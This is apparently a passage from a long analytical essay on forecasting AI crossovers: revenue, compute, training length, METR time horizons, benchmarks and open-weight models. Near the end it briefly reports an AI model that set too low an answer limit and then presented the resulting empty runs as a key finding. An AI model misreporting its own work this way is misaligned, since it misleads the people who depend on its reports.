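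Epoch concluded that the fast growth could last three to six years, but its own figures imply one to three. Its range would be right if decentralized training grew 4-fold a year. Epoch may have used that rate by mistake, because it is the rate at which the gap closes when decentralized training grows 20-fold a year and its rival grows 5-fold. How soon a network reaches its ceiling depends on its own growth, not its rival's.

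With the bitcoin-sized ceiling, decentralized runs would reach at most about a twentieth of the size of ordinary runs, in late 2028, and then fall further behind. With the Folding@home ceiling, they would never exceed about 1/160 of the size of ordinary runs.

The crossover looks nearer if we compare the speed of the machines instead of the size of the runs. The fastest active network Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was about 300 times slower than the biggest data centres. According to Epoch, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3-fold a year. If networks kept getting 20 times faster every year, the formula gives a crossover after just over three years, when the network would be about 12,500 times faster than in 2025. Epoch's highest ceiling for speed was a 3,000-fold increase, so the network would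 still fall short, by a factor of four instead of more than a thousand. Cheaper chips would narrow the gap a little further.

These forecasts assume that somebody will pay for training over the internet, but the companies with the most money have little reason to do so, since they can build more efficient data centres.

If the trend held, the largest decentralized training run would reach about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant AI reported in March 2026 that it had finished a 72-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or a twentieth of the 2026 figure. The model was much larger than earlier decentralized ones, but training it took no more computation than the biggest run Epoch had already counted.

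### Anthropic against OpenAI

In February 2026, Epoch AI forecast when the revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would overtake that of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies report a run-rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each company's figures, starting when the company first reported a run-rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's run-rate had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. The fitted lines crossed at about $43 billion in August 2026, a date that has since passed. The 90% interval for the crossover date ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

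The fits were very close, but Epoch found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7-fold a year since July 2025. If so, the crossover would come in December 2026. The companies expected even slower growth. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and Anthropic for 4-fold at most. Starting from run-rates of $21 billion and $9 billion at the end of 2025, those plans imply a crossover around the middle of 2027. Epoch warned that its interval covered only the noise in the data, and in a newsletter it called extending recent trends an aggressive way to forecast revenue.

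The crossover came sooner than forecast. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, to $30 billion. OpenAI disclosed revenue of $2 billion a month at about the same time, and the industry blog SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* (2026) dated the crossover to April. If both companies grew steadily through the quarter, Anthropic passed OpenAI in about mid-March.

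| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | $21 billion |
| Run-rate, about the start of April 2026 | $30 billion | $24 billion |
| Run-rate, July to August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | About $17 billion | $10 billion |

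Run-rates respond to growth sooner than actual revenue does, so the quarterly crossover came later. The second quarter was the first in which Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset* (2026), which cited figures from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal published them on 18 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anyone waiting for quarterly figures would have learned of the crossover in August, the month Epoch had named, four or five months after the run-rates crossed.

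The leaked figures held up. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gave revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Subtracting the leaked second-quarter figure leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, which is consistent with Bloomberg's later report that revenue grew more than 140% between the two quarters.

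### Do the two companies count revenue alike?

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, and in early April the difference was large enough to change which company was ahead. Both sell partly through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. When a customer spends a dollar on Anthropic's models this way, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*.

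There are two ways to compare the companies' revenue on the same basis. One is to count OpenAI's cloud sales in full, which would add up to $8 billion to its run-rate, according to one of Albergotti's sources. That would have raised OpenAI from $24 billion to as much as $32 billion, above Anthropic's $30 billion, and Albergotti concluded on 10 April that Anthropic probably hadn't caught up yet. The other is to deduct the providers' cuts from Anthropic's figure, which would lower it by 6 to 10%, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). That would leave Anthropic at $27 to 28 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's $24 billion.

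Both companies had a stake in the argument because they were preparing to sell shares. In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of overstating its run-rate through its arrangements with Amazon and Google, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business can legitimately reach different conclusions, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer.

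Anthropic's run-rate was approaching $45 billion by May, and its second-quarter revenue was higher than OpenAI's by either method. The crossover on comparable figures therefore happened between March and May 2026. This was three to five months before Epoch's central date, and within its 90% interval but close to the early end.

Epoch's projection for OpenAI was nearly exact, since the company's run-rate was just over $40 billion in August. Almost all of the error came from underestimating Anthropic. On the fitted trend, its run-rate would have been about $18 billion at the end of March, but it was $30 billion. The slowdown Epoch had detected in the second half of 2025 did not continue into the next quarter, when Anthropic grew faster than ever. Moving a measured growth rate towards the average is usually sensible for a fast-growing niche, but it would also have made this forecast worse.

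### Why growth didn't slow with size

Companies with billions in revenue almost never multiply it several times in a year, as Mauboussin's counts of large companies show. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew that fast, so Anthropic did not grow mainly by taking customers from OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that their combined run-rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

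You and Bye suggest that a new product caused the acceleration. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became much more useful around the time Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Something similar had happened at OpenAI, which earned $28 million in 2022, mostly before it launched ChatGPT, and reached a run-rate of $1 billion the next year. Its growth then slowed to threefold. Each improvement in what the models can do may open a market with its own S-curve, and the sum of several S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. A forecaster who fits one curve to the early customers would then set the ceiling too low.

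A second reason is that Anthropic, unlike Kramer and Haigh's energy sources, could expand without waiting for new factories. It could grow so quickly only because it rents most of its computing power and other users still had most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. In 2026 it agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year for a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second site. Its spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to a reported $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third, staying between half and two thirds of revenue.

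Anthropic's growth did slow soon after it took the lead. Its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second, while OpenAI's rose nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growing 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But July's run rate of $65 billion a year already implied $5.4 billion a month, and revenue averaged only about $5.7 billion a month over the third quarter, so most of the quarter's increase seems to have happened before August.

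In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown more to competition than to size. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may dip in summer. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If it does, revenue is growing in bursts, as wind and solar power did in the countries Jakhmola and colleagues studied, and one slow quarter is weak evidence about its ceiling.

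OpenAI also changed its behaviour after losing the lead. It cut prices and concentrated on agents for businesses, and its business sales doubled in the third quarter. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a contract with Microsoft had held the company back and that Anthropic had shown the value of selling through many cloud providers, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* ("OpenAI's third-quarter revenue expected to rise 50% to $10 billion"). She expects sales through these providers to help in 2027. At the third-quarter growth rates, OpenAI would need more than six years to regain the lead, but the difference between 50% and 47% in a single quarter is far too small to support such a long forecast.

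Growth this fast can't last long. You and Bye calculate that if the leading companies' revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't treat this as a forecast. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will have reshaped the economy.

### The longest useful training run

Some crossover forecasts predict when a trend will reach a limit rather than overtake a rival. For example, Epoch AI forecasts, as described in the first section, that the training time of the largest models will reach its longest sensible length in about May 2027. Longer training would then stop being a source of growth.

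A short calculation gives the limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run takes *T* years. The run has to start *T* years before that date, with the methods and chips available then. If progress multiplies the value of each unit of spending by e^*r* a year, starting *T* years early divides it by e^(*rT*). The useful computation is then proportional to

*T*e^(−*rT*)

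which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. Epoch estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance. Multiplied together, that is a factor of 4.05, so *r* is ln(4.05) = 1.40, and the longest sensible run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simple version gives exactly the central figure in Epoch's fuller calculation.

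Both lines are uncertain, and the limit depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch's range is 2-fold to 6-fold a year. At 2-fold, the longest sensible run is about 12 months, and training time reaches that limit around May 2028. At 6-fold, the limit is under six months, and training time already reached it in early 2026. Faster progress therefore ends the growth in training time sooner, even though that growth contributes to progress. The calculation also assumes that developers can add new chips partway through a run and that improvements arrive smoothly.

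Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, this growth will slow unless developers add chips faster. Without the 1.4-fold yearly contribution from longer training times, the computation used by the largest runs would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. If decentralized training kept growing 20-fold a year, it would then close a thousandfold gap in four years, compared with five by the rounded figures.

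### A part that grows faster than the whole

The leading AI developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The world probably had 12 to 16 million in operation, so the two companies used roughly a fifth of the total.

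In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two companies start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share rises by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The crossover formula with a gap of 5 gives the date at which they would use every AI chip in the world:

ln(5) / ln(4/3) = 5.6 years

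That can't happen while anyone else uses AI chips. Even before then, everyone else's growth would have to slow sharply. The rest of the world's computing power would still grow 2.75-fold in the first year, but by the fifth year it could grow only 1.3-fold, and in the sixth it would have to fall to zero.

Fisher and Pry's model keeps the companies' share below 100% by applying constant growth to the ratio of their computing power to everyone else's. In the first year of Epoch's example, that ratio rises by a factor of 1.45. At that pace, the two companies would reach about 62% after five years, rather than the 84% that constant 4-fold growth would give. With the world total still tripling each year, their own growth would fall from 4-fold to about 3.5-fold a year. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would miss this slowdown, which starts years before the companies run out of chips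 to take over.

Newer figures suggest less room for growth than Epoch's example. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while spending on computing is rising 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to headline figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026. If the two companies' combined computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, it would reach the impossible point of exceeding the world's total in 3.7 years instead of 5.6, or around autumn 2029. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also want more chips. By Epoch's estimates, the five companies already used between 38% and 51% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025.

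The figures also imply a smaller crossover. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. If each company's computing power grows in line with its spending, Anthropic catches up around spring 2027. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, though, because the companies pay different prices for chips. Epoch's ranges for the two companies also overlap, so the starting gap could be much smaller or larger than its median estimates suggest.

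Once the leading developers have taken over most of the available chips, their growth will depend on how fast the world can make more. Epoch estimates that keeping up 4-fold growth would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it is $1 trillion in 2027 and merely doubles each year, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If investment levelled off instead, companies would still add chips every year, and the chips would still improve, but the computing power behind new models would grow much more slowly than it has since 2023.

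## Crossover forecasts about AI capabilities

People also forecast when AI capabilities will overtake an incumbent, which is usually a fixed level of human skill, such as a gold medal in a school mathematics contest or the work an engineer finishes in a month. A fixed standard doesn't grow, cut its prices or improve in response to competition, so its growth factor in the crossover formula is 1 and the time to crossover is ln(*G*)/ln(*g*).

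AI capabilities are harder to measure than market share. A terawatt-hour is the same quantity whoever generates it, but researchers have to invent tests of ability, and a growth rate means little without knowing which test it is based on. Some tests have a top score, so results must flatten as models approach it, while others have no upper limit in principle. Unlike a market crossover, which reflects what buyers did, a capability crossover shows how a model performed under test conditions, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

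### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure with no maximum score comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

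METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

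ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*(ln *H* − ln *t*)

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero and the chance is one half.

*tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should have completed about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Results varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

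A crossover with human skill on this measure therefore takes years, even when the chart shows it as a point. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at the same speed, about two doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a task that a 2025 model completes half the time would be completed 80% of the time by a model 14 months later. With *b* at 0.8, going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length takes nearly eight doublings, or about four and a half years.

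### How the extrapolations turned out

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend held and carried over to real work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks by March 2030.

The trend got steeper. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In November it moved to a new, harder set. On that set, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), which is about tenfold growth a year.

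The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and extends three of METR's earlier estimates to November 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Horizon it implies for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 212 days | 8 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 29 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 139 hours |
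| Measured, on the new tasks | | Up to 27 hours |

Only the first row is a real forecast, because METR calculated the other two using data that covered most of 2025. That forecast was too low by a factor of more than three. The last estimate, which used the shortest series, was too high by a factor of five.

Some forecasters expected even faster growth. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a version in which each doubling came sooner than the one before. A commenter in tdo's thread read its chart as showing a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. The commenter was right about that year, since the best model METR measured in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, completed tasks of about five hours only half the time.

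The doubling time did not settle back to seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little for a possible speed-up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which Cotra wrote for Planned Obsolescence a few weeks later, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

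The November reading of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the one that replaced it. Neither forecast can be scored cleanly, because METR had changed the tasks in between and the year had a few weeks left. But the episode resembles a pulse in solar installations, in that the forecaster moved most of the way towards one very strong data point and the next reading was less dramatic.

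### Dates for a month's or a year's work

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, sets four human thresholds: a workday of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. A horizon of 27 hours has passed the first. With growth of tenfold a year, the formula gives

ln(167/27) / ln(10) = 0.8 years

for the working month, or about September 2027, and October 2028 for the working year. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the dates would be mid-2028 and mid-2030. The paper treats dates of this kind as extrapolations, and warns against reading them as forecasts of when products will be replaced.

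As in the first section, errors in the starting level matter less than errors in growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, a shift of that size would move a crossover date by only about four months.

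Two problems could affect the estimated growth rate. First, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Second, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal steps on the chart therefore do not always represent equal steps in difficulty, so a change in the trend's slope could come from the scale rather than the models.

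Cotra discusses a further doubt about very long tasks. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but most year-long projects consist of many shorter ones. If an agent can reliably do two-week tasks and keep good notes, it may be able to make progress on projects of any length, and the horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project well might itself take two months.

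### Tests with a top score

Scores on a bounded measure can rise quickly until they near the maximum, as they did on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of that tier when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

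The score rose almost twentyfold in 14 months and can now rise by at most another 2.5%. An S-curve fitted to it would correctly find a ceiling, but that ceiling is the test's maximum score. The test can no longer show whether the models' mathematical ability is also levelling off. Early on, a bounded score misleads in the other direction. A forecaster who saw 5% in July 2025 could not tell whether the other 95% of problems were slightly harder than the solved ones or out of reach.

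METR's measure has a hidden ceiling of the same kind, set by its longest tasks. Its test set for Opus 4.6 included 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. Because there were so few failures, the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the whole set and had estimated the rest.

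### How forecasters have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks, which included questions on AI results that would be known within three years. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

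| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated AI progress, though the experts were closer. The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. Four results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since whatever made models better at one test probably helped with the others. The participants also gave their answers before ChatGPT came out. Still, all the errors were underestimates,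 as the IEA's were for solar power.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The 2022 results are a weak reason to suspect that these dates are too late, because outperforming professionals across a whole occupation is very different from passing a test with an answer key.

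### Open-weight models chasing closed ones

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while a closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. Open-weight models overtaking closed ones would be closer to a market crossover, because closed models keep improving too.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days between the first time a public closed model reached the open model's score on a common index and the date the open model's weights became public.

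| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag has fluctuated for more than two years without a clear trend. Ergo's figure is a poor measure of the open frontier because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Ergo. The lag is also smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Closed developers may also have had equally good models in private for some time.

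If open models always trail closed models by three or four months, they are improving no faster and will never overtake them. This pattern is plausible because followers can copy published methods and learn from the leaders' products, which makes it cheaper to catch up but helps little in getting ahead.

Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) imply that open models will overtake closed ones in time horizon in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Using METR's data, Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, estimated that open models trail by about 4.4 months, so closed models have a horizon 1.74 times as long. But it found that the open horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the closed one every 5.5. The result depends on the 5.5-month figure. If the closed horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, closed models are pulling further ahead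 and the figures imply no crossover.

The choice of test can also produce a false crossover. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. Once the leading models score near the maximum on a test such as FrontierMath's hardest tier, the followers will eventually do so too, and the gap on that test will close even if a gap remains on harder problems.

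### Do measured crossovers overstate real ones?

Most capability tests use tasks that a computer can mark, and AI may be unusually good at those. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

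METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research and designing graphics. A score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of the models' mistakes from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment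 with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the largest estimate of how much benchmark trends overstate the length of task that models complete with 80% success. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI, Naam calculates that the trends overstate it by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The benchmark figures are themselves estimates, converted from scores on Epoch's index. Critics objected that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

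The opposing argument is that sceptics have predicted or reported a slowdown too early before. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that the improvement from one OpenAI model to the next was slowing. But on METR's measure, the horizon of OpenAI's models rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about two hours for o3, released in April 2025. The sceptics may still have been right that the gains from making models bigger were shrinking. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning instead, so one S-curve may have been flattening while another took off, as may also have happened with AI companies' revenue.

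Both sides can accept most of this evidence. They disagree about whether open-ended work follows checkable work after a delay, which would only postpone the crossovers, or has a lower ceiling. Epoch's tests offer a little support for a delay. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered also makes the finding that no model meets the standard on any task more likely to hold. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, but those are only two readings, a month apart, and Epoch may not have run the two rounds in exactly the same way.
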